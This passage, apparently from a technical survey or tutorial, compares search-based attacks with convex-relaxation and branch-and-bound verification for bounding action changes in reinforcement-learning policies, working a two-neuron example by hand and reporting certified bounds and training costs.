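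Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one, or rules one out, in time polynomial in the network's size. Such an algorithm would let us solve other hard problems, including Boolean satisfiability, just as efficiently.

A logical formula is easy to encode as a ReLU network. Each input represents a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "A or B or C" becomes the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which outputs 1 if all three statements are false and 0 otherwise. Further units check that every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input that passes all the checks exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that decides whether such an input exists also decides whether the formula has a solution.

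NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so a particular policy may be much easier to verify. A smaller radius also helps, because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small box. The same policy can be easy to verify at a radius of 0.01 and hard at 0.075.

### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming reaches the exact answer by giving each undecided neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output x, the constraints are

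x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ u·a, x ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The constraints force x = z when a = 1 and x = 0 when a = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle again. A solver therefore starts from the triangle program and works through choices of a until its upper bound meets the best solution it has found.

The running time depends heavily on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues allowed one hour per image, and the solver finished for every network they had trained with a relaxation. For an ordinarily trained network at a radius of 0.05, it left about 41 percent of the images undecided, proving only that between 53 and 94 percent were vulnerable. That network had 200 hidden neurons, not many more than the 128 in a typical control policy, but it had far more inputs.

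### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers already split a problem into cases. Specialised verifiers do the same with faster bounds that run on graphics processors:

1. Bound the output over the whole perturbation set with a cheap relaxation, and search for a counterexample.
2. If neither settles the question, pick an undecided neuron and create one case in which its input is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0.
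3. Bound the output in each case. The larger result is an upper bound for both together.
4. Discard the cases whose bound is low enough, and split the others again.

Splitting once on the sign of x is enough to bound ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) exactly. If x is positive, the output is x − x = 0, and if x is negative, it is 0 − 0 = 0.

Splitting on a hidden neuron helps only if the bound uses the new condition, which CROWN alone cannot do when it maximises over the box. β-CROWN adds the condition to the quantity it bounds. In a case with z ≥ 0, the output f is at most f + βz for any β ≥ 0, so β-CROWN carries f + βz back to the observation instead of f, and chooses β and the slopes α together by gradient descent. For example, suppose f = −x and z = x, with x between −1 and 1. In the case x ≥ 0, the bound without β is 1, but setting β = 1 cancels the two terms and gives the exact bound, 0.

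When no undecided neurons remain in a case, the network is linear there and the best β gives the true maximum. Branch and bound therefore reaches the exact answer for any ReLU network, given enough time. If it stops early, the largest bound among the remaining cases is still a certified upper bound. Verifiers can also add cutting planes, extra linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states. Mao and colleagues show that, under the worst order of splits, branch and bound with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than with a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer.

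A verifier splits the input range of a tanh unit into shorter pieces, because tanh has no on and off states to split on. The relaxation error shrinks as the pieces get shorter, so the bound can get arbitrarily close to the true maximum, but finitely many splits usually do not make it exact.

For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the box of observations instead. Halving each coordinate once gives 32 smaller boxes for five inputs, but 131,072 for Walker2d's 17 inputs. When there are few enough boxes to check, splitting also reduces the error from turning action intervals into a bound on KL divergence, because the intervals are narrow in a small enough box.

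Most verifiers check a yes-or-no property, such as whether the mean action can move by more than 0.35. Repeating the check with different thresholds bounds the maximum change. If a search has found a change of 0.2 and the certified bound is 0.5, each completed check at the midpoint halves the gap, so five checks reduce it from 0.3 to less than 0.01.

### What verifiers could solve by 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on shared problems, using rented machines of equal price. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Time limits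 ranged from 20 seconds per case for small text classifiers to an average of one hour for a network with 1.2 million inputs.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or about 94 percent. It proved 1,982 of the solved cases safe and found counterexamples for the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

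SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branch and bound. Comparing it with the winner suggests how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent of the winner's total. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of branch and bound, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the designers of some benchmarks had removed cases that CROWN could already prove.

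ACAS Xu, the oldest of several benchmarks that involve control, has 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons and five outputs, and the aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score, much as a DQN agent takes the action with the highest. When Katz and colleagues introduced these problems, verification took days on some and never finished on others. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 cases within the 116-second limit for each, while SuperSimple solved 92.

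The difference was greater on cersyve, a set of 12 safety problems that combine a controller, a model of the system and a certificate network. Each property must hold over a whole bounded state space, so the relaxations start from very wide ranges. α,β-CROWN proved six cases and refuted the other six, while SuperSimple also refuted six but proved none.

Two further benchmarks cover a six-input controller for a simulated quadrotor and a four-input controller for a taxiing aircraft. No benchmark contains a walking-robot policy such as Walker2d or Humanoid, which have 17 and 376 inputs. The results for networks with two to six inputs may not hold for such policies, especially where a verifier relies on splitting the input box.

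Some moderately sized networks are still hard to verify. For one 2026 benchmark, the designer ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 image problems, using classifiers trained to be easy to certify. About 5 percent of the runs, and 14 percent for one network, ended without an answer. He selected 60 of the problems, mostly hard ones, for the competition, and the winner solved 38.

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produces it. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Rounding can cause errors, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. A claim of safety is harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can test by running the network. Ladner and colleagues therefore propose, as a long-term goal, that verifiers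 also produce proofs of safety.

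## The methods compared on a network small enough to solve by hand

A policy with two hidden neurons is small enough to run each of these methods by hand and compare the results with the exact answer. Suppose the observation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the network computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

μ = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The policy is Gaussian with mean action μ and variance 1. The true state is s = (0, 0) and the radius is 1, so each coordinate of the observation can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. At s both neurons receive 0.5, so the mean action is 0, and the KL divergence at any other observation is μ²/2.

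### The exact answer

Each neuron is either on or off, which leaves four cases:

- If both are on, μ = 2x₂, which is at most 2.
- If only neuron 1 is on, μ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. Neuron 2 is off only if x₁ ≤ x₂ − 0.5, so μ is again at most 2x₂, and therefore at most 2.
- If only neuron 2 is on, μ is negative.
- If both are off, μ = 0.

The largest mean action is therefore 2, which occurs wherever x₂ = 1 and x₁ is at least 0.5, for example at the corner (1, 1). Changing the sign of x₂ swaps the two neurons' values and negates μ, so the smallest mean action is −2. The worst-case KL divergence is 2²/2 = 2.

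### Searching the box

Both neurons are on near s, so the KL divergence there is 2x₂² and its gradient is (0, 4x₂). The gradient is zero at s itself, so a search that starts there without noise returns 0.

If the search instead starts at (0, 0.01) and uses Andam and colleagues' step size of ε/K, which is 0.1 for ten steps, each raw gradient step multiplies x₂ by 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. After ten steps x₂ is 0.01 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 0.289. This gives μ ≈ 0.58 and a KL divergence of about 0.17, a twelfth of the true maximum.

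Six more steps of the same size would reach μ = 2. But if the step size is always ε/K, the result approaches only μ ≈ 1.04 as K grows, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.55.

Sign steps of 0.1 do much better from the same start. The first five raise x₂ to 0.51 and leave x₁ at 0, because the gradient's first coordinate is zero while both neurons are on. Neuron 2 is now off, so μ = 0 + 0.51 + 0.5 = 1.01 and the KL divergence is 0.51. Since μ now increases with both coordinates, the next five steps raise x₁ to 0.5 and x₂ to 1.01, which is clipped to 1, the edge of the box. At (0.5, 1), μ is exactly 2.

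One round of power iteration needs a single gradient. Near s the signs of that gradient are (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on the random starting direction. At (0, 1) the neurons receive 1.5 and −0.5, so μ = 1.5 and the KL divergence is 1.125. The quadratic approximation predicts 2 there because it assumes that neuron 2 stays on, but neuron 2 turns off at x₂ = 0.5. Further rounds return the same direction, but five sign steps of 0.1 from (0, 1) move x₁ to 0.5 and reach the true maximum after six gradients in total.

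The result of SGLD depends heavily on the scale of its noise. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues report β = 10⁻⁵ and call it the temperature, but in their update formula β is the inverse temperature. If 10⁻⁵ is the temperature, the noise in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 per step, and ten raw-gradient steps give an average KL divergence of only 0.003. If it is the inverse temperature, the standard deviation is about 141, and nearly every step lands on a random corner of the box, where the KL divergence is 2 or 0.125 with equal probability. The gradient then has little influence on the search, but the results are far better here because half of the corners are optimal.

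### Bounding the mean action with IBP and CROWN

IBP gives each neuron's input a centre of 0.5 and a radius of 1 + 1 = 2, so the input lies between −1.5 and 2.5 and the output between 0 and 2.5. Subtracting one output interval from the other puts μ between −2.5 and 2.5, so the KL divergence is at most 2.5²/2 = 3.125.

CROWN uses the same input ranges. The upper line for neuron 1 has slope 2.5/4 = 0.625 and equals 0.625(z₁ + 1.5). Neuron 2 enters with a minus sign, so it needs a lower line αz₂. The usual rule gives α = 1 here, because 2.5 is larger than 1.5. Back-substitution then gives

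μ ≤ 0.625(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − (x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) = −0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ + 0.75

The right-hand side is largest at (−1, 1), where it equals 0.375 + 1.625 + 0.75 = 2.75. By symmetry μ is at least −2.75, so the KL divergence is at most 2.75²/2, or about 3.78.

CROWN takes more work than IBP but gives a looser bound, because at (−1, 1) the line with slope 1 allows neuron 2 to output −1.5. The actual mean action at that input is 0.5.

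Whether IBP or CROWN gives the tighter bound depends on the radius ε. For any ε of at least 0.25, the true maximum of |μ| is 2ε, the IBP bound is 2ε + 0.5, and the CROWN bound is 3ε − 0.25. At ε = 0.25, CROWN is exact and the IBP bound is twice the true maximum. The two bounds are equal at ε = 0.75, and IBP is tighter above that.

DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) states that a minor change in a neuron's input range can change DeepPoly's output bounds a lot. In the example, if the constant in z₁ and z₂ were 0 instead of 0.5, both inputs would range from −2 to 2, the rule would set α to 0, and CROWN would give the exact answer, 2. With a constant of 0.001, the rule would set α to 1 and the bound would jump to almost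 3.

### Removing the looseness

For the original network, the CROWN bound on μ depends on the slope α as follows:

- 2.5 − 0.5α if α is at most 0.625
- 1.25 + 1.5α if α is at least 0.625

The best slope is therefore 0.625, which gives a bound of 2.1875 and a KL divergence of about 2.39. Gradient descent on α, starting from 1 with a step size of 0.1, passes through 0.85, 0.7 and 0.55 and reaches 0.6 at the fourth step, where the bound is 2.2. If the step size stays constant, α then oscillates around the best value.

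At α = 0.625 the upper and lower lines are parallel, so Fast-Lin would have given 2.1875 without any optimisation.

The triangle linear program also gives 2.1875. Its solution lies at (0.5, 1), where z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0. The program correctly sets the output of neuron 2 to 0, but it allows neuron 1 to output 0.625 × 3.5 = 2.1875 instead of 2, so all the remaining looseness comes from the upper line of neuron 1. The solution is also a useful guess for the worst observation, because running the network at (0.5, 1) gives μ = 2, the true maximum.

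Splitting on neuron 1 removes its upper line. If neuron 1 is on, its output is exactly z₁, and CROWN with its usual slope for neuron 2 gives

μ ≤ z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂ ≤ 2

If neuron 1 is off, μ = −ReLU(z₂), which cannot exceed 0. CROWN gives a looser bound of 1.5 for this case, which is still below 2. The larger of the two cases' bounds is therefore 2, which is exact.

Splitting on neuron 2 leaves the upper bound on μ at 2.1875, because both cases still use the upper line for neuron 1. The roles are reversed for the lower bound, which only a split on neuron 2 improves. A program that does not use this symmetry therefore needs one split for each bound. With IBP, however, splitting on neuron 1 changes nothing, because z₁ can still reach 2.5 while the output of neuron 2 is 0.

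A verifier can also split the box of observations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes two rules for choosing which coordinate to halve. The simpler rule halves the longest side of the box. The other multiplies the length of each side by the size of that coordinate's coefficient in the linear bound, and halves the side with the largest product.

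The CROWN bound above has coefficients −0.375 and 1.625, so the second rule chooses x₂. Halving x₂ leaves the bound at 2.5 with the usual slopes, but halving x₁ lowers it to about 2.17. Li and colleagues generally prefer the second rule but note that it doesn't always help.

The program can split the range of x₁ in half at 0, then split the right-hand half again at 0.5. Taking the smaller of the IBP and CROWN bounds for each of the three boxes gives 1.5, 2 and 2. The same boxes also work for the lower bound on μ.

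Better constraints can make splitting unnecessary. A theorem in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives the tightest convex region for a single ReLU in terms of the neuron's separate inputs instead of their weighted sum. For neuron 1 it yields two upper limits on the output:

ReLU(z₁) ≤ (x₁ + 1) + 0.25(x₂ + 1)

ReLU(z₁) ≤ 0.25(x₁ + 1) + (x₂ + 1)

The average of the two right-hand sides is 0.625(x₁ + x₂ + 2), which is the upper line of the triangle. Enforcing both limits separately is stricter than enforcing their average. At (0.5, 1), the first limit allows an output of at most 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and a linear program with these limits has a maximum of 2.

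Relaxing the two neurons jointly also works, as it does for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Here the joint region can include the constraint that the first output exceeds the second by at most x₂ + 1, which is never more than 2.

### The results side by side

The table shows the work needed to bound μ from above and below. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. According to Li and colleagues, a back-substitution takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass.

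| Method | Value for \|μ\| | KL divergence | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient steps from s | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 10 gradients |
| Raw gradient steps from (0, 0.01) | ≥ 0.58 | ≥ 0.17 | 10 gradients |
| Sign steps from (0, 0.01) | ≥ 1.01 | ≥ 0.51 | 5 gradients |
| Power iteration, one round | ≥ 1.5 | ≥ 1.125 | 1 gradient |
| Sign steps from (0, 0.01) | ≥ 2 | ≥ 2 | 10 gradients |
| Power iteration, then sign steps | ≥ 2 | ≥ 2 | 6 gradients |
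| **Exact** | **2** | **2** | 4 on/off cases |
| CROWN, split on one neuron per direction | ≤ 2 | ≤ 2 | 4 back-substitutions |
| Triangle linear program | ≤ 2.1875 | ≤ 2.39 | 2 linear programs |
| CROWN, best slope | ≤ 2.1875 | ≤ 2.39 | 2 back-substitutions per slope tried |
| IBP | ≤ 2.5 | ≤ 3.13 | 2 forward passes |
| CROWN, usual slope | ≤ 2.75 | ≤ 3.78 | 2 back-substitutions |

Errors look larger in the KL divergence than in the mean action because the divergence depends on the square of the shift. CROWN with the usual slope overstates the largest shift in the mean action by 38 percent and the largest KL divergence by 89 percent. The weak search from (0, 0.01) finds 29 percent of the largest shift and only 8 percent of the largest divergence.

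Suppose a robot with this policy can tolerate a shift of 2.1. No search will find a counterexample. Without a split or an extra constraint, though, neither the triangle program nor CROWN with any choice of slopes can prove that none exists.

### Where two neurons are too few

The search is easy here because the network has no peaks below the global maximum. Sign steps of 0.1 reach |μ| = 2 within 15 steps from almost any starting point where at least one neuron is on. The exceptions are points on the line x₂ = 0, where the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero in a triangle at the left edge of the box, where both neurons are off, but this triangle covers only a sixteenth of the area. The example therefore cannot show how often a search in a trained policy stops at a local maximum.

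With only two coordinates, searching is also unnecessary. Checking the four corners gives the exact maximum shift, and about one in 70 random guesses comes within 5 percent of it. Neither shortcut is reliable for Walker2d or Humanoid.

Because the network has a single hidden layer, IBP computes the input ranges of both neurons exactly. CROWN-IBP and full CROWN therefore give the same result, and looseness in the upper bounds does not build up from layer to layer. With only one action dimension, turning the interval for μ into a bound on KL divergence adds no error either.

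One split per direction was enough because a single upper line caused all the remaining looseness. In a larger policy, dozens of neurons may contribute looseness. The weights here were also hand-picked to make the two neurons partly cancel, so the gap in this example can't be used to estimate the gap in a trained policy.

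## How wide the gap is and what each method costs

For trained policies, the gap between the bounds from search and relaxation can be very wide, and it depends heavily on the training method. In 2026 Andam and colleagues recorded both kinds of bound on the same policy during training. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues published certified upper bounds for sixteen DDPG and PPO policies, half of them trained with the penalty on action change.

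### Search and relaxation on the same policy

Andam and colleagues compared one round of power iteration with ten steps of SGLD while training a PPO policy against the relaxation bound, which they also recorded. They describe the distance between the relaxation and SGLD as a "huge gap".

Power iteration found larger values than SGLD, so part of this gap comes from SGLD falling short of the true maximum. The rest, between power iteration's values and the certified bound, could come from power iteration also falling short, from the bound being loose, or from both.

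The gap is also smaller when measured in actions than in KL divergence. If a certified bound on the divergence is 100 times the value a search finds, the corresponding shifts in the mean action differ only by a factor of 10. Converting action intervals into a bound on KL divergence also accounts for some of the gap.

However, this policy was a favourable case for relaxation, because training against a relaxation usually tightens its bounds, as Gowal and colleagues and Salman and colleagues found for image classifiers. An ordinary PPO policy would probably have a wider gap.

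### Certified action changes for DDPG

Zhang and colleagues computed certified intervals for the actions of DDPG policies on five tasks and averaged them over 50 episodes. The perturbation radius is in standard deviations of each input coordinate. Actions run from −1 to 1, so no interval can be wider than 2. In the table, "penalised" means they trained the policy with the robust regularizer and a relaxation.

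| Task | Radius | Certified distance, ordinary | Certified distance, penalised | Average interval width, ordinary | Average interval width, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 3.972 | 0.181 | 1.386 | 0.057 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2.612 | 0.050 | 1.448 | 0.025 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 0.992 | 0.787 | 0.992 | 0.787 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | 1.491 | 0.202 | 1.054 | 0.142 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 2.484 | 0.169 | 0.821 | 0.050 |

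The penalty reduced the certified distance by a factor of 52 on Hopper, 22 on Ant, 15 on Walker2d and 7 on Reacher. On InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole, it reduced the distance by only about a fifth, probably because the policy has to respond strongly to small changes in the pole's angle to keep it balanced.

The comparison is biased against the penalised policies because Zhang and colleagues bounded them with IBP, usually the loosest relaxation, and bounded the ordinary policies with the tighter CROWN. The DDPG networks have hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, much larger than those of the usual PPO policy, but IBP still gave narrow intervals for the networks trained against a relaxation.

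The distances in the table appear to be larger than necessary. They seem to be diagonals of the box that the action intervals form. For InvertedPendulum, which has a single action, the certified distance equals the full width of the interval. A distance measured from the action at the true state s would equal the full width only if that action always lay at one end. The diagonal is still a valid upper bound, since the action at s lies inside the box, but measuring from that action could reduce the bound by up to half.

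Zhang and colleagues call the bounds for ordinary policies mostly vacuous, meaning they rule out almost nothing. That description is a little too harsh for Walker2d, where the average interval covers 41 percent of the possible range, but fair for Hopper, where it covers 72 percent. Individual states can have much wider intervals than these averages.

The penalised Hopper policy is stable on average, because its true action change cannot exceed the certified bound of 0.050. The ordinary policy's true action change could be anything up to 2.612. Training with the penalty may have made the policy less sensitive, made the relaxation tighter, or both, and upper bounds alone cannot show which. To show that the ordinary policy is less stable, a search would have to find an observation that moves its action by more than 0.050.

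### Certified KL divergence for PPO

The results for PPO differ even more. The last column below shows each penalised bound on KL divergence converted to total variation distance with the exact formula for Gaussians of equal covariance.

| Task | Observation coordinates | KL bound, ordinary | KL bound, penalised | Total variation, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 32.16 | 0.123 | 0.20 |
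| Walker2d | 17 | 31.56 | 0.098 | 0.18 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 925,140 | 3.529 | 0.82 |

The bound for the ordinary Humanoid policy is a KL divergence of 925,140, which corresponds to a shift of about 1,360 standard deviations in the mean action. This is too large to be useful. For the ordinary Hopper and Walker2d policies, the bounds correspond to shifts of about 8 standard deviations, at which the two action distributions barely overlap.

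Taking square roots measures the improvement more fairly, in terms of the shift. By that measure, the penalty tightened the bound by a factor of about 16 on Hopper, 18 on Walker2d and 500 on Humanoid. Some of this improvement could come from greater action noise, because the same shift gives a smaller divergence under a noisier policy.

Even the best of these certificates is too weak to give a guarantee on the return. With rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum and γ = 0.99, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues is informative only if the worst-case total variation distance is below about 0.005 in every state. The corrected version averages over states instead of taking the maximum, but even with the tighter constant that average must be below 0.01, and the certified value for Walker2d is 0.18.

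A heavier penalty would tighten the certificates further, but Zhang and colleagues note that this reduces performance. In the extreme case, a policy that ignores its observation has a certified action change of 0 but cannot walk.

### Finding out which bound is at fault

Branch and bound could find the true worst-case action change for a small policy. A PPO policy for Hopper has 11 inputs, 3 outputs and 128 hidden neurons. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are larger, with 300 neurons, and verifiers now handle them within two minutes per case. However, the Hopper policy has about twice as many inputs, and its tanh units may require more splitting than ReLUs.

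The test would run as follows:

1. Sample some states from ordinary episodes.
2. At each state, record the largest shift of each mean action that a search finds and the interval that the relaxation certifies.
3. Let a verifier narrow the range between the two by checking one threshold after another.
4. Compare the result with both starting values.

Suppose the search finds a perturbation that moves the mean action by 0.1, and the relaxation certifies an upper bound of 0.9. If the verifier shows that the true maximum lies between 0.10 and 0.13, the search was nearly right and the relaxation was loose. If the maximum lies between 0.85 and 0.88, the search missed most of the action change, and the policy is much more fragile than it seemed from the search alone.

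Hopper needs six such bounds per state, one in each direction for each of its three motors. With five checks per bound and one minute per check, a state takes half an hour and 100 states take about two days on one machine. That is acceptable for an audit but far too slow for a training run like the one Zhang and colleagues describe, where PPO visits 2 million states and reuses each ten times. Even at one second per bound, computing six bounds for each of those 20 million uses would take almost four years.

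A test that needs less computation can also partly show where the gap comes from. One can add restarts to the search, optimise the slopes of the relaxation, and see which bound moves. If optimised slopes cut the certified value from 0.9 to 0.3, at least 0.6 of the original gap of 0.8 was looseness in the relaxation. If neither bound moves, the test is inconclusive, because both bounds may still be far from the maximum.

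### Why ten search steps do not make training ten times slower

Training alternates between simulation, in which the agent collects experience, and optimisation, in which the program updates the networks. Only optimisation contains the penalty. Let f be the share of ordinary training time that goes to simulation, K the number of search steps, and c the time for one search step divided by the time for one ordinary update. A search then multiplies the total training time by

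f + (1 − f)(1 + cK)

If simulation takes 90 percent of the time, updates take the rest, and a search step takes as long as an update, then ten search steps per update double the total time. If simulation takes 50 percent, the total becomes six times as long.

This is how Zhang and colleagues explain the moderate slowdown they observed. But in Andam and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, simulation took only about a fifth of PPO's training time. With c = 1, ten search steps would make training take almost nine times as long. In practice c should be well below 1, because an update also trains the value network, whereas a search step only requires a gradient with respect to the observation. At c = 0.3, training would take 3.4 times as long.

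The amount of computation also depends on the training schedule. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues leave the penalty off for the first million of 2 million training steps, and their settings list five SGLD steps for this algorithm rather than ten. The average over the whole run is 2.5 SGLD steps per update.

### Measured training times on HalfCheetah

Andam and colleagues timed several robust training methods on ordinary processors, using policies with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The table gives their results as multiples of PPO's total time. "KL penalty" is the regularizer of Zhang and colleagues, which uses relaxation to bound the maximum. Advis, the method Andam and colleagues propose, uses the certified action intervals to estimate the return under attack. WocaR-RL trains an extra network for a similar purpose, and SA-ATLA trains a second agent as the adversary.

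| Method | Total | Simulation | Optimisation | Relaxation, within optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 | none |
| KL penalty | 1.86 | 0.32 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Advis, similar batches | 1.42 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.31 |
| Advis, larger batches | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.11 | 0.32 | 1.78 | 0.01 |
| SA-ATLA | 2.14 | 0.65 | 1.47 | none |

The KL penalty nearly doubled both the optimisation time and the total time. Computing the relaxation accounts for about 60 percent of the extra time. Another 13 percent is simulation time, which the penalty should not affect, so differences in implementation explain part of the slowdown. The backward pass through the bound probably accounts for most of the rest.

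By the formula above, this penalty adds about as much work as one extra update. Ten search steps would therefore take less time than the relaxation only if each took less than a tenth as long as an update. One round of power iteration should take at most about as much time as the relaxation, and probably less.

The two Advis rows show how much such figures depend on batch size. With larger batches and five parallel simulators instead of two, the relaxation took less than half as long, and the whole run was faster than ordinary PPO. A program can compute bounds for many states in a few large matrix multiplications, so fewer, larger batches reduce overhead.

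WocaR-RL spends almost no time on relaxation. According to the pseudocode, it computes the action intervals once per batch of experience, whereas the KL penalty needs new bounds after every update. Its optimisation is still slower than the KL penalty's, probably because it has an extra network and uses gradient searches to find the worst action in each interval. Each search takes 50 steps in the original code.

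Testing a finished policy can take far more compute than training it. IBP certifies the action intervals for a 1,000-step episode with about as much compute as 2,000 forward passes, but the strongest attacks on the return require training a new adversary for each configuration. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 trained attackers per agent, and evaluating six methods took about 8,292 processor-hours per environment. These attackers measure lost reward rather than the change in action that the certificates bound.

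### Atari and image input

Both approaches slow training more when the inputs are images. Zhang and colleagues report that training on one graphics card took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 hours with a gradient search and 50 hours with a relaxation. The penalty was off for the first quarter of training. If that quarter ran at ordinary speed, the rest took about 3.2 times as long as ordinary training with the search and about 4.1 times as long with the relaxation.

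These runs covered only 6 million frames, far fewer than most published DQN results use, so the difference in hours would be larger in a full-length run. Zhang and colleagues note that loss fusion could reduce the computation their relaxation needs to about that of IBP.

The benefit of the extra ten hours was a large difference in what the relaxation could prove. These figures give the share of actions in the test games that no perturbation of 1/255 per pixel can change:

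| Game | Trained with a search | Trained with a relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0% | 100% |
| Freeway | 0% | 100% |
| BankHeist | 0% | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 0% | 47.5% |

For Pong and Freeway, the relaxation certifies that no action can change on the tested episodes, so the gap there is zero. In RoadRunner, 52.5 percent of the actions have no certificate, although a 50-step attack did not reduce the score. The relaxation may be loose in those states, the attack may have missed harmful perturbations, or the changed actions may not lower the score.

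Even with a radius of one brightness step per pixel, an image's thousands of pixels can all change at once. The Atari networks also have three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, so the bounds can loosen across more layers than in a two-layer control policy.

### Larger observations and more actions

Hopper and Humanoid have the same radius of 0.075, but a corner of the Humanoid box is almost six times as far from the true state in Euclidean distance. The certified shift for the penalised Humanoid policy is about five times Hopper's. The larger box is only one possible cause of the larger shift, because Humanoid also has 17 motors instead of 3 and its policy may have learned a different noise level.

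With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, a Humanoid policy has about six times as many weights as a Hopper policy, and most of the extra weights are in the first layer. Each gradient step and each back-substitution therefore takes roughly six times as much arithmetic. CROWN-IBP also needs 34 back-substitutions for Humanoid's outputs instead of 6 for Hopper's. Together, these increases raise its total work by a factor of more than 30. IBP avoids the second increase because it bounds all outputs in one pass.

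When a search always stops after ten steps, its total work doesn't reflect how much harder the search becomes. The work per step rises only sixfold, although the box has many more directions to explore. With relaxation, the loss of accuracy is visible as a larger certified value.

A larger radius makes branch and bound slower, but it affects only the accuracy of ten gradient steps or one relaxation, not their running time. The radius alone does not determine how tight a certificate can be. The penalised Reacher policy has an average interval width of 0.142 at a radius of 1.5, while the penalised InvertedPendulum policy has an average width of 0.787 at a radius of 0.3.

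## Which bound trains more robust policies

The robust regularizer uses one number for the worst-case action divergence at each sampled state, so anyone training with it must choose between the lower bound from search and the certified upper bound from relaxation. Zhang and colleagues trained policies both ways in 2020. Search gave better results for PPO, relaxation gave better results for Atari games, and neither was better on all tasks for DDPG. Researchers have studied the same choice in more depth for image classifiers.

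### How each bound can mislead training

Minimising a lower bound can leave harmful observations that the search rarely finds. Suppose the divergence at some state has two peaks in B(s), one of 0.5 and one of 0.4, and the search finds the first in 99 of 100 runs. Training lowers that peak until the search usually returns 0.05. The second peak may still be 0.4, because it seldom contributes to the penalty.

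Minimising a loose upper bound can flatten the policy more than necessary, meaning that the policy responds too weakly to its observation. Let w measure the strength of the response. Suppose the policy loses (w − 1)² in return, so that w = 1 is best without an attack, and its true worst-case divergence is w². With a penalty weight of 0.1, training minimises

(w − 1)² + 0.1w²

and settles at w = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A relaxation that overstates the shift in action by a factor of 3 overstates the divergence by a factor of 9. Training then minimises (w − 1)² + 0.9w² and settles at about 0.53.

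Dividing the penalty weight by 9 brings w back to 0.91, so a constant overestimate does no harm if one tunes the weight. The same is true of a search that always finds a quarter of the true divergence. Errors that differ between policies are more serious because changing the weight cannot correct them. Suppose two policies both have a true divergence of 0.1, but the relaxation gives 0.2 for one and 2 for the other, whose neurons partly cancel. The penalty then favours the first policy even if the second earns more. A search makes the opposite error if it finds 0.1 for two policies but misses a peak of 2 in one of them.

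### The attacks used for scoring

Zhang and colleagues tested each PPO and DDPG policy with five attacks, ran 50 episodes per attack, and used the lowest of the five average rewards as the policy's score. Two of the attacks are random perturbations and the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. A third uses a critic from training. For PPO, this critic estimates only the value of a state, so the attack looks for the observation ŝ with the lowest estimated value. This makes the attack weak, because that value measures how bad it would be to be in ŝ, not how bad the action chosen at ŝ would be in the true state s.

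The fourth, the robust Sarsa attack, trains a new critic for the finished policy:

1. Run the policy and record its states, actions and rewards.
2. Train a network Q(s, a) to predict the return that follows each action, using Sarsa, a standard algorithm for evaluating a fixed policy.
3. While training Q, penalise large changes in its prediction when the action moves slightly. Convex relaxation bounds the largest such change.
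4. At each step of a test episode, use gradient steps to find the observation ŝ in B(s) that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)).

Without the penalty in step 3, the critic can have steep slopes that do not reflect real differences in return, and these can misdirect the search. On Hopper, the penalty made the attack much stronger, reducing the ordinary PPO policy's reward to 779 instead of 2,757. On Humanoid, it made the attack weaker, with a reward of 1,036 instead of 716.

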